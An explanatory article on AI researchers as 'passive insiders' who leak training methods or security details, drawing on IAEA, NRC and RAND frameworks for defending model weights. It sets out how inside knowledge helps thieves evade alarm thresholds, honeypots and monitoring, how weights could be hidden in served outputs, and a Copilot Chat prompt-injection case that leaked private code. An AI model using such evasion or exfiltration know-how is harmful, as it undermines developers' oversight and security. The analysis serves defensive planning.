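# AI researchers as passive insiders: leaks of training methods and security details

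## What is a passive insider, and when is an AI researcher one?

A passive insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation who knowingly gives an attacker information but takes no other part in the attack. The term comes from nuclear security, where the usual example is a plant worker who tells saboteurs which pumps matter but doesn't join in the sabotage. A researcher at a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, can also be a passive insider. Suppose a researcher tells an acquaintance from a rival company over dinner how the researcher's employer gets a better model out of the same computing power, knowing that the method is secret and that the acquaintance wants it for the rival. The researcher does nothing else to help the rival, such as copying files or tampering with alarms.

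What the acquaintance gains depends on which of the developer's secrets comes up. The best-known secret is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it. A frontier model has far too many weights for anyone to memorise, so leaking them requires transferring the file, not just talking.

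An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calls these "algorithmic insights". Some are long and intricate, but others take only a few sentences to explain and so fit easily into a conversation, such as which data to leave out or which promising idea a team tried for months and then dropped.

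A developer's security architecture covers where it stores its model weights, who can access them and what its security staff monitor. A researcher may learn parts of this just by doing the job. A thief could use that knowledge to plan how to steal the weights, though a rival could not use it to build a better model.

### The IAEA's categories of insider

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear technology, published the current edition of its non-binding guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* in 2020. The agency defines an insider as somebody with authorised access to nuclear material, to associated facilities and activities, or to sensitive information, who could commit or facilitate a harmful act. Under this definition, a person with such access is an insider whatever they intend, and access to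 sensitive information is enough.

According to the IAEA, insiders have at least one of three advantages over an outside attacker: access, authority over other staff, and knowledge. Knowledge alone can be enough for a passive insider, so a researcher with no administrative rights over any storage system can still be one.

The IAEA first distinguishes unwitting insiders, who intend no harm and do not know that an adversary is exploiting them. Its example is an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. Insider adversaries, by contrast, act with awareness, intent and motivation. The agency lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as possible motives, alone or in combination, and divides insider adversaries by what they are willing to do.

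A passive insider adversary gives another adversary information for use in a malicious act. Passive insiders would not take part in any other way, and would probably stop if they were likely to be identified. Active, non-violent insider adversaries work by stealth or deceit. They might steal material, all at once or gradually, or help outsiders by opening doors and disabling or ignoring alarms, and they may also pass on information. Active, violent insider adversaries do the same things but are also willing to use force against staff. The IAEA warns that a non-violent insider may become violent as circumstances change.

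The "information only" part of the definition means that a passive insider's disclosures do harm only if a second adversary uses them, whereas an active insider can steal alone.

The IAEA expects both passive insiders and active, non-violent insiders to stop if identification becomes likely. It writes that an active, non-violent insider might risk detection but probably not identification. Such a person might accept a guard discovering an open door, for example, as long as nobody learns who opened it. In practice, the two types differ in how much there is to discover. An active insider who disables an alarm leaves a trace inside the facility, while a passive insider who shares information in a restaurant does not. Fear of identification therefore restrains a passive insider only to the extent that the person believes somebody could trace the leak.

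Some writers on computer security use "passive insider" for an employee who causes harm unintentionally, through carelessness or by falling for a trick. The IAEA would call that employee unwitting. In the nuclear sense, a passive insider knows what is going on and is passive only in leaving the attack itself to others.

### Design basis threats

The IAEA intends these categories to help planners write profiles of attackers and build scenarios for testing a nuclear facility's defences. The profiles go into the state's design basis threat, if it issues one. This is the official description of the attackers, including insiders, that a facility's protection must be able to withstand.

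The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants in the United States, has included design basis threats in its rules since 1979. It requires plants to defend against them "with high assurance" and lets each plant decide how. The public rule describes the attackers only in general terms. The NRC keeps details such as specific weapons in restricted documents because they would help a real attacker.

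A design basis threat describes the attackers that an operator must defend against, and the government is responsible for anything worse. In *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that accompanied the last major revision of its rule, the NRC argued that there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. Its staff therefore look at tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and ask law enforcement and intelligence agencies to comment. The NRC left attack from the air out of the 2007 rule because, it reasoned, active defence against aircraft takes military weapons, which is more than anyone can expect of a private guard force.

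Where that line falls is open to dispute. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2010 that the revised threat fell far short of what the intelligence community thought attackers could do. He cited a 2006 finding by Congress's auditors that NRC staff had cut weapons from the draft after the industry objected.

The NRC tests plants against this description. In force-on-force exercises, mock attackers with the stated capabilities try to destroy enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. According to Lyman, before September 2001 nearly half of the plant sites failed to stop a team of three, although managers had known the exercise date for months. In 2008, when the exercises used a larger threat, the NRC recorded two failures in 24 inspections.

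### Inside help in the US rule

The American wording on insiders is much shorter than the IAEA's. *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), describes a trained and determined attacking force that may have "knowledgeable inside assistance", which may be active, passive or both. The examples of active help are to "facilitate entrance and exit, disable alarms and communications, participate in violent attack". The only example of passive help is to "provide information".

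The same words appear twice, once for sabotage and once for the theft of nuclear material usable in a weapon. Both lists include "an internal threat" as a separate item, presumably to cover insiders who act without an outside force. The clause doesn't address whether a passive helper would stop when threatened with identification, and it has no category for unwitting helpers. The IAEA's guide is therefore more informative about the person who only talks, but the American rule is the one that binds plant operators.

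The American design basis threat seems to have once assumed a less capable insider. According to Lyman, the threat in the 1990s was a single team of three attackers helped by one passive insider, who could supply information about the plant but would not join the assault. Lyman's source was a 2005 *Time* article, so this is second-hand. It also seems to conflict with the NRC's 2007 statement that active assistance had long been part of the threat. The public record does not settle the question. One possible explanation is that the public rule allowed for either kind of help, while the restricted details that plants trained to assumed one passive insider.

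In response to the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plants in April 2003 to prepare for a stronger threat. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to rewrite the rule and to consider twelve factors, including help from several people employed at the facility. The new rule took effect on 18 April 2007 with two changes that concern insiders.

The NRC deleted the word "individual" from the clause on inside assistance, to leave open how many insiders there might be. It also credited the attackers with "sufficient knowledge to identify specific equipment or locations" needed for a successful attack, and noted that this knowledge could come from an insider. The second change matters for insiders who leak information, because a plant must now plan for attackers who already know what to target, whether or not anyone identifies the source.

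One member of the public asked the NRC to make the insider in its rule an active participant. The NRC replied that the text already allowed for that, since the word "or" leaves the choice to the attacker. It refused the same person's request to cover National Guard members and emergency responders, because they are not part of a plant's workforce and may not enter its protected area without an escort. The IAEA, by contrast, counts first responders, vendors, contractors and inspectors as potential insiders if they have occasional authorised access.

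The 2007 wording on inside help is still in force and appears unchanged in the online text current to 16 July 2026. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal of 26 June, would change the surrounding rules. Among other things, it would drop the minimum of ten armed responders per site and cut the number of tactical drills from four a year to two. It would not change the description of inside help, and plants would still have to protect against the threat in § 73.1. The proposal is not yet law. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which tracks the NRC's published plans, gave 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final version. In late October, gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a reactor licensing rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that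 the NRC had completed under Executive Order 14300.

### RAND's grades of attacker

A regulator who issues a design basis threat picks one attacker that every plant of a given kind must defend against. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* instead ranks attackers by what it calls operational capacity (OC) and leaves developers and governments to decide which level to defend against.

| Grade | Attacker |
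|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs |
| OC2 | Professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly those of states |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions |

Each grade has a matching security level (SL). A developer at SL3 should be able to stop most attackers up to OC3, and one at SL5 should have a good chance of stopping even a leading state that has made the theft a priority. RAND uses a parallel set of "insight" levels (ISL) for protecting algorithmic secrets.

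RAND puts insiders in OC3, which suits an employee who sets out to take the weights using their own access. That grade may understate the threat from a passive insider, who leaves the attack to someone else with any level of capability. If the person a researcher talks to at dinner reports to the intelligence service of a leading state, the developer may be facing an OC5 operation that now has inside knowledge as well. SL3 protection, which is designed for OC3 attackers, would not be enough against it.

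### Sorting the cases

Five short examples show where the lines fall for an AI researcher.

| What the researcher does | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describes an unpublished training method to someone who is collecting it for a rival | Passive | Knowingly gives information and does nothing else |
| Tells an attacker which team holds access to the storage for the weights | Passive | The attacker, not the researcher, will act on it |
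| Answers a stranger's friendly questions at a conference without noticing their purpose | Unwitting | Has no intent to help and no awareness of the exploitation |
| Secretly uploads files to a private account | Active, non-violent | Takes the material by stealth |
| Switches off a log so that nobody sees an intruder's access | Active, non-violent | Does the same job as disabling an alarm |

The two passive cases differ in what the researcher gives away. Naming the storage team gives someone else information that helps them commit a theft, which is what the nuclear definition covers. Describing the training method discloses the valuable information itself, so no break-in is needed. Whether guidance written for nuclear plants can be extended to that second case is a separate question.

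Conduct will not always fit one row. A researcher who prints a page of results and takes it to the dinner belongs with the active insiders. On one reading of the IAEA's wording, the researcher is still only providing information. But the agency also counts sensitive information among the things an insider might steal, and smuggling a document out of the building is an act of stealth that a guard or a monitoring system could catch. The same researcher may have been passive for a year before that evening and become active only when the acquaintance asked for something in writing.

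An insider can also be only partly aware. For example, a researcher might tell an old university friend about a method they know is confidential, without knowing that the friend is collecting information for a foreign government. The IAEA's test is whether the insider knows about the exploitation, so "unwitting" is the closer fit, though an employer might well see it differently because the researcher broke its trust on purpose.

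Whether a researcher is a passive insider also depends on who receives the information. A researcher who reports a safety problem to a regulator may disclose confidential details, but this does not make the researcher a passive insider, because a regulator is not an attacker. A researcher who resigns and joins a rival is harder to classify. Strictly, this person is no longer an insider, because he or she no longer has authorised access, but he or she still remembers the former employer's methods.

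## What do AI researchers know that an attacker would want?

An attacker might want to learn from a researcher how to build the model and how the developer protects it. Most researchers know much more about building, because that is their job. They learn about protection by using systems that other people designed.

### How to build the model

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), counts a technique or piece of know-how as an algorithmic insight only if it is novel and materially improves AI systems. The definition excludes model weights, raw training data and hardware. It also excludes knowledge that is already public, unless a developer has packaged it into its own implementation.

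RAND sorts insights into three groups by the stage of a model's life cycle at which they apply. Its examples are all public now, but an insider could have leaked any of them before publication.

Training-time insights concern the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. They include the model's architecture, the choice of data and the best way to use a given amount of computing power. For example, a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text. In its 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and would do better with smaller ones trained on more text. A rival that heard that one sentence before publication could have changed its plans for its next model.

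Post-training insights apply after that first phase and usually cost much less to use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then uses those predictions to train the main model to give answers people are more likely to prefer, which makes it much better at following instructions.

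Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, more useful or cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them all at once. Checking takes the large model less time than writing the same words one by one.

Researchers also know what did not work. A team may try ten ideas over several months and keep one, and only that one will appear in the finished code. The other nine remain in old documents, chat messages and people's memories. A rival who hears about them can skip those experiments, and nobody outside will notice that it did. RAND held a workshop with twenty experts for its report, and its scheme for coding their discussions includes "the importance of knowing what does not work".

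Published figures for a model's cost can leave this work out. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note excludes its earlier research and experiments. But a list of failures is a less reliable guide than a working method. An idea may have failed because the team made a mistake, or because the test model was too small to benefit, and a rival who trusts the list could pass over a good idea.

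### Six properties of a secret

RAND describes six properties of an insight. Four affect how easily it leaks: its size and complexity, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it, and how much outsiders can observe from the finished product. The other two affect how much an attacker would want it. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks, and shelf life is how long it stays valuable before others discover or surpass it.

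The report's examples range from a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a custom training pipeline (the software that takes a model through training) with tens of thousands of lines of code. The table applies the six properties to a typical case of each.

| Property | Trick that fits in three sentences | Pipeline of tens of thousands of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One person can remember it and repeat it accurately | Nobody can recite it, but a person can describe its design |
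| Breadth of access | May stay within a small team until others have to apply it | Many engineers work on it, and most know only their own part |
| Medium | Memory, a chat message, a line in a settings file | Code repositories and the documents that explain them |
| Observability | Often none, if it leaves no mark on the model's behaviour | Outsiders see the resulting model but little of the code |
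| Transferability | Often high, because it depends on little else | Often low, because it relies on the developer's own hardware and tools |
| Shelf life | Can end overnight if somebody publishes the same idea | Parts go out of date one at a time |

A passive insider can reveal a training technique in full but can only outline the pipeline, because handing over the pipeline itself would mean copying files, which would make the researcher an active insider. The outline may still be valuable, since it can include the order of the training stages, the mix of data and the settings that mattered most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe can exist at once as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. Securing the code therefore doesn't stop a developer from describing the recipe in conversation.

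RAND sees no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The core idea is compact, and workshop participants thought an insight of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The easier a technique is to observe from outside, the less an insider can add to what outsiders already know. When reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were released, competitors could see that the approach worked without needing a leak. But a subtle change to the training data may leave no visible sign, so a rival would have to discover it independently or hear about it from someone who knows.

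### Why limits on data transfer protect weights but not ideas

A model with one trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A 5,000-word description of how the developer trained it, at about six bytes a word, is about 30 million times smaller, at 30 kilobytes.

Suppose a developer allows no more than 1 gigabyte a day to leave the servers that hold the weights. A thief would need 1,000 days to copy out the whole 1-terabyte file, which gives security staff plenty of time to notice. The 30-kilobyte description would get out in under three seconds, and a limit low enough to block it would also block ordinary email.

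A researcher can also leak this information by speaking, without using the network. Reading all 5,000 words aloud at 150 words a minute takes about 33 minutes. RAND's coding scheme similarly describes insights as ideas that people can share in a 30-minute call.

The pipeline is much closer in size to the description than to the weights. Fifty thousand lines at 40 bytes each come to 2 megabytes, half a million times smaller than the weights file. That is far too long to recite, but a transfer limit designed for weights wouldn't stop someone from copying it, so the developer would need some other control.

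RAND's two reports reflect this difference. The 2024 report on weights calls for developers to keep them only on servers, never on laptops, from SL2 upwards. In the other, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate insights completely, because they are spread across so many people, devices and documents. Six of the 44 attack methods they list are new since the report on weights, mainly because people can communicate insights. These include drawing a researcher into conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

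A researcher's knowledge can also help an attacker who already has the weights. Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that running a stolen model may require knowing its exact architecture, which the weights do not always reveal. A researcher could fill in the missing details in conversation. Nevo considered such gaps minor compared with the cost of producing the weights.

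### Tacit knowledge

Even a full and honest description may not be enough to reproduce a result. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people have not written down, often because they would struggle to put it into words. In AI training, it includes recognising from early measurements that a run is going wrong, and judging whether to stop it, adjust it or wait. A recipe might include a cap on the size of each update to the weights, a standard way of keeping training stable, but it probably won't cover everything to try if the run becomes unstable anyway.

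Nick Joseph of Anthropic, a frontier developer, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes a podcast, that people often get something wrong when they first try to train a much larger model. Extra computing power then fails to produce a better model. The same thing would happen if the approach had reached a fundamental limit, and Joseph said it is always hard to know which is the cause. A rival working from a leaked description would also have to consider whether the researcher left something out or remembered it wrongly.

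Joseph was talking about scaling in general, so this is only indirect evidence about leaks, but it suggests some caution about the 30-minute call. Only one of the twenty experts at RAND's workshop had expertise in AI research, and most of the others came from security. They are well placed to judge how easily an idea leaks, but less so to judge how much work it takes to get the idea working. The RAND report says that a stolen recipe is only valuable to somebody with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it.

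How much tacit knowledge protects a developer depends on who receives the leak. Another frontier developer already employs people who have trained very large models and may lack only the leaked idea. A team that has never trained a model of that size would need much more help.

Unlike a stolen document, a passive insider can provide some of that help. If the recipient's training run fails in an odd way, they can go back to the researcher and ask whether the researcher's team ever saw the same thing. The answers will include some things the researcher never thought to write down.

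### What researchers know about security

Developers do not publish what each employee knows about their defences, but people's jobs roughly suggest it. A typical researcher logs in to the company's computing cluster, loads saved copies of models and requests access to new projects. Along the way, the researcher learns which systems hold those models, how login works, who approves requests and which colleagues have unusually wide access.

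Researchers also learn about some controls by triggering them. When a monitoring tool blocks an upload, for example, the researcher learns that it blocks that kind of upload, but not the rule behind the block or what else the tool detects.

Infrastructure and security staff know details of the company's systems that few researchers need for their work. Infrastructure engineers know where the backups are, how the internal networks connect and which accounts can override normal permissions. Security staff know which events set off an alert, how the company manages its encryption keys and which weaknesses it has found but not yet fixed.

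Some people will know a good deal about both training methods and security. Engineers who keep a large training run going for weeks have to understand the storage and networks in detail, and a company's earliest employees may have set up systems that a security team now manages. Knowledge of training methods also spreads beyond the researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that many techniques have to reach engineers and IT staff before the developer can apply them.

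Some facts that matter for security will not seem secret to a researcher. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the software people use to train models and monitor training depends on many other packages, and that some of it carries a warning that it is not meant for secure environments. A researcher may think of mentioning the team's tools as shop talk, but a thief could use that information to look for a way in.

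### How widely developers share what they know

The less a developer restricts information internally, the more any one researcher can give away. There is little public evidence on how much frontier developers restrict it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented company, where a researcher who works on data asks a colleague on another team how a new training recipe depends on the data mix. If there are no restrictions, the colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. In the version they label "current best practice", the company has proper logins and encryption, but any employee can still open any team's repository.

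Elsewhere, the same report suggests that most frontier developers might already have the measures in its two lowest levels. The second level, ISL2, includes sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, which is stricter than the invented company's "current best practice". The report relies on expert opinion and published literature rather than a survey of developers, so it doesn't establish which description is more accurate.

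OpenAI, at least, has tightened its rules on internal access. In July 2025, the AI news site The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI employees could now access only projects for which they had specific clearance, a practice known as "information tenting". When the o1 model was new, people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The change implies that at least some project information used to circulate more freely.

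Other kinds of information reach most of the company. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) report in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* that OpenAI's internal data platform has more than 3,500 users and 70,000 datasets. Emma Tang, who runs data infrastructure there, later told the technology news site VentureBeat that over 4,000 of about 5,000 employees used her team's data tools. The platform also holds business and product data, and users can query only the tables they have permission to open, so these figures don't show how many people can read the training recipes.

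### AI assistants as a route to restricted knowledge

Internal AI assistants could give employees information they don't have permission to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant trained on a developer's whole codebase, or allowed to search it, could suggest code containing a restricted method to an employee without access to the repository it came from. The employee wouldn't have to break in or even be looking for the method. The researchers report that security staff at frontier developers see this as a growing concern.

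In the report's main real-world example, researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker could use a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, to extract code and access keys from other people's private repositories. The attacker planted instructions for the assistant to follow. This proves that an assistant with wide access can leak what it reads, but not that employees are learning restricted methods from their own company's tools.

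Assistants with that kind of access exist. VentureBeat reported, based on information from OpenAI, that 95% of OpenAI's engineers use its coding agent, Codex, which reviews every proposed code change before it enters the codebase.

OpenAI has also described how it limits a different assistant, which answers employees' questions about company data. Research is among the departments that use it. The assistant draws on Slack messages, Google Docs, Notion pages, and descriptions of datasets that Codex writes after reading the code behind them. Xu and colleagues call its access "strictly pass-through", meaning employees can use it to query only tables they could already open. A separate service checks permissions for the documents. If the controls work as OpenAI describes, this assistant avoids the fault RAND warns about, because it never has broader permissions than the person asking.

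Two features could still cause leaks. The assistant can save information from one employee's conversation to a memory it uses for everyone, and Codex's descriptions may summarise code that some readers are not allowed to open. To prevent this, the company would have to control access to the memories and summaries as carefully as it controls access to the original conversations and code.

Even with perfect permissions, an assistant makes it easier for employees to learn things they were always allowed to see. Tang told VentureBeat that finding the right table among the 70,000 datasets is the assistant's hardest task, and her team estimates that each query saves two to four hours of work. Employees might previously have had access to thousands of files but no time to find the one that mattered. Now they can ask in plain English and get a short summary, which is far easier to remember and repeat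 in conversation than the original code.

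## How does knowledge of a developer's defences help someone steal the weights?

To steal a model's weights, a thief has to find a system that holds them, get into it and move a very large file out before anyone intervenes. A passive insider, who gives information and leaves the theft to somebody else, can make each step easier.

### What inside knowledge saves a thief

An outsider who has broken into a company's network usually doesn't know where the valuable files are. Looking for them is risky, because security staff set alarms for accounts that try to open systems they don't normally use. An insider who names the right system spares the thief most of that search.

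Inside knowledge also helps a thief choose a way in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND warns that extra protection against one category does not make up for a gap in another. An employee of the developer may already know roughly where such a gap is, while an outsider may have to test many methods to find it.

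The IAEA points out that insiders can pick the most vulnerable target and the best time to act, such as during maintenance. A passive insider can tell an outsider which target and time to choose. At an AI developer, the best time might be a week when staff are moving systems and expect unusual activity.

Knowledge of the defences helps a thief partly by reducing the need to test them. The IAEA wants operators to investigate suspicious behaviour because it may be preparation for an attack, and one of its examples is a person who triggers an alarm to watch the response. A thief who already knows how the guards respond can skip that test, so the guards lose a chance to notice that someone is planning a theft.

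### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the weights are on one of ten systems. A thief can try two systems before security staff step in, and has a 30% chance of stealing the weights if one of them is the right system. Without help, the thief has a 20% chance of trying the right system, so the overall chance of success is 20% of 30%, or 6%. If an insider reveals which system holds the weights, that chance rises to 30%.

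Even a tip that is right only half the time helps the thief, who can try the named system first and then pick one of the other nine at random. This gives the thief about a 17% chance, almost three times the original figure.

These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which improvements still help after a leak.

| Situation | Thief's chance without the tip | Thief's chance with a correct tip |
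|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6% | 30% |
| Staff step in after one attempt instead of two | 3% | 30% |
| Twenty possible systems instead of ten | 3% | 30% |
| Stronger protection cuts success at the right system to 10% | 2% | 10% |

Catching thieves sooner or giving them more places to search halves the risk from an uninformed thief, but neither reduces the risk from one who goes straight to the right system. Stronger protection on that system cuts the risk from either thief to a third. A developer worried about passive insiders should therefore rely less on defences that depend on a thief having to search for the weights.

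The example leaves out a good deal. Real attempts are not independent, and faster detection might also stop an informed thief partway through.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. This requirement, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, matters because an army can replace a stolen key much faster than a whole cipher system.

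Much of a well-designed defence works even if a thief knows about it. If a researcher reveals which standard encryption method protects the weights, a thief still can't read the file without the key. If changes to sensitive code need approval from two people, a thief who knows the rule still needs the second person's approval. At SL4, RAND also suggests a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights, and knowing about the wait doesn't let a thief avoid it.

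RAND's advice for SL3 includes what amounts to a test of the principle. An outside team of expert attackers receives the system's design, its code and an employee's login, then tries to break in. If the team fails, a leak of the design would probably do the developer little harm. RAND also recommends independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. An insider who gives away the secrets of one layer should therefore leave the rest intact.

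The principle fails when a flaw hasn't been fixed, because only attackers' ignorance of it keeps them out. The developer may also have little time to fix it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022.

Anyone who learns the names of the few people who can approve a copy of the weights knows whom to deceive or pressure. A developer can't easily replace those people, though it can change a password in minutes. Routines, such as the hours when nobody reviews the logs, are easier to change than staff, but the developer has to realise that it should change them.

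Honeypots don't work on a thief who knows about them. They are fake targets, such as a file that looks like the weights and raises an alarm when someone opens it. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 and would keep most employees from knowing which ones are in use, although it adds that many experts consider them ineffective.

The IAEA asks operators to keep information about possible weaknesses in their security "highly protected and compartmentalized", meaning split up so that few people see much of it. It also warns that knowing where nuclear material is, or when it will travel, might help an insider succeed. It wants a record of who has looked at sensitive information and when, protected from tampering.

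The IAEA's advice is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. The principle is that designers should not rely on secrecy, and the advice applies where an operator still has to. RAND combines the two. At SL4, it treats important details of the weight security system as sensitive and tells staff not to discuss them outside secure locations, even though outside experts have tested that system with full knowledge of its design.

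Details of a system that passes such a test may still be worth keeping secret, because the test shows only that one team failed to get in, and a leading state may know of flaws that the team did not. However, people can't point out mistakes in a defence if they can't see how it works. A reasonable compromise is to let many qualified people examine the design while sharing the list of unfixed faults only with those fixing them.

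### Limits on how fast the weights can leave

Some defences, such as a limit on outbound traffic, still work when the thief knows about them. Suppose that hardware allows no more than 1 megabit per second in total to leave the servers that hold the weights. A 1-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it out would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, even if an insider had told the thief the exact limit.

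RAND's suggested limits are much tighter. At SL3, one option lets approved researchers run any code on the weights if the total output stays below a limit, such as 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware must enforce a limit on all connections combined, such as 5% a year. At that rate a full copy would take 20 years, while the 1-megabit limit would let out almost four copies a year.

The more recent *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives these limits a central role. It is a first draft of requirements for stopping the most capable states, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each sit inside a single building, and uses hardware to cap how much data can leave them. The cap is meant to prevent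 theft of the weights even if nobody detects the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues published the design publicly, which would make little sense if it depended on secrecy.

A leak weakens an alarm threshold more than it weakens a cap. The IAEA describes insiders who take nuclear material in amounts too small for the measuring equipment to register, and a data thief can do something similar. If an alarm goes off when more than 10 gigabytes leave in a day, a thief who doesn't know the figure may well exceed it, while one who does can stay just below it and take a terabyte in slightly over 100 days. Once the threshold leaks, it only limits how fast a thief can take data unnoticed, so the developer should choose one that would slow theft enough even if every thief knew it.

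A cap on outbound data also depends on defenders detecting the theft while it is under way. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this by assuming a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 2%, a theft lasting 93 days has about a 15% chance of going unnoticed. If an insider explains what the monitoring looks for, and the daily chance falls to 0.5%, the thief's chance of finishing rises to about 63%, even though the theft still takes 93 days. Such a leak would not matter if the cap stretched the theft over 20 years, because the model would be obsolete by then.

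#### How small is a stolen model?

The calculation so far assumes that a thief needs the whole file. Brown and colleagues found that weights can shrink far more than developers had assumed, enough to cut the transfer time from months to days. RAND had already advised developers in 2024 to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. At a tenth of the size, the 93-day transfer in the example would take about nine days, and the developer would have to lower the cap to 100 kilobits per second to make it take 93 days again.

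#### Models that serve the public

Tight caps on outgoing data are hardest to apply to the servers that answer customers' questions, because a popular model has to send out a lot of text. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a thief who controls such a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. With a 1-terabyte model and 1 terabyte of traffic a day, the theft could take about a day.

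Their defence relies on a model's answers being largely reproducible. A model picks each word partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the question, the answer and the seed, a separate trusted server can run the model again and check whether it gives nearly the same answer. The way chips do arithmetic causes small differences between runs, and a thief can hide data only within those differences. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this left room for hidden data in less than 0.5% of the traffic, which would stretch the one-day theft to more than 200 days.

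Rinberg and colleagues published the whole method, including its code, and their proofs hold even if the thief knows how the checking works. Since the trusted server may check only a sample of the answers, the thief must not be able to predict which ones. If a random process chooses them, no employee can know the choice in advance and leak it. The results still depend on the strong assumptions that the checking server and the logs are trustworthy and that the thief has no other way to get the weights out of the building. The tests also used models much smaller than frontier models.

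Another approach is to send less data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, shortened and compressed a model's answers to about 3% of their original size, which could let a developer set a much lower cap without turning customers away. In their most extreme method, a small model outside asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and then improves its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave. On a set of school maths problems, the small model corrected 23% of the mistakes that the large model would not have made. It corrected 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain there came from the extra thinking.

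*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes the company's controls on outbound bandwidth. The commentary rates the security of frontier developers in general at about SL3. RAND calls for hardware limits on every connection starting at SL4.

RAND interviewed 32 specialists and reported a heated debate about how useful rate limits are. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their cap works only if a model is much larger than the outputs that have to be sent out, and that developers would otherwise need different controls.

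### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND's rules on copying the weights get stricter at each security level (SL). At SL2, researchers may still make untracked copies, but the same storage rules apply to every copy, and the developer must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers can't make extra copies for convenience. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy, such as one for a new data centre.

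This seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which more possible hiding places made an uninformed thief less likely to succeed. Centralising the weights does give up the protection of a secret location, but one conversation could destroy that protection, and a developer with only one location can spend much more on securing it. If that cuts a thief's chance of success to 5%, an uninformed thief does slightly worse than the 6% in the original example, and an informed one does far worse than the 30%.

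RAND also limits who can work with the weights and how. At SL3, even authorised staff use software that does not let them read the weights directly, unless they work on an isolated network. RAND suggests three limits on numbers:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights with restricted output.
- 50 people may have direct access on an isolated network.
- 20 people may be able to make copies.

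Limits on who can access the weights are aimed mainly at active insiders and at outsiders who take over an employee's account, and affect passive insiders less directly. A shorter access list leaves a thief with fewer useful accounts to attack, but it also makes each name more valuable to the thief. A developer that gives fewer people access should therefore be more careful about who knows their names.

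RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND itself thinks that safer software for working with the weights removes much of the conflict between security and productivity.

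### Which leaked details matter most

The harm from a leaked detail depends on how much work it saves the thief and how quickly the developer can change what it describes. A developer often won't know that a passive insider has talked, so in practice it can rely only on changes it makes routinely.

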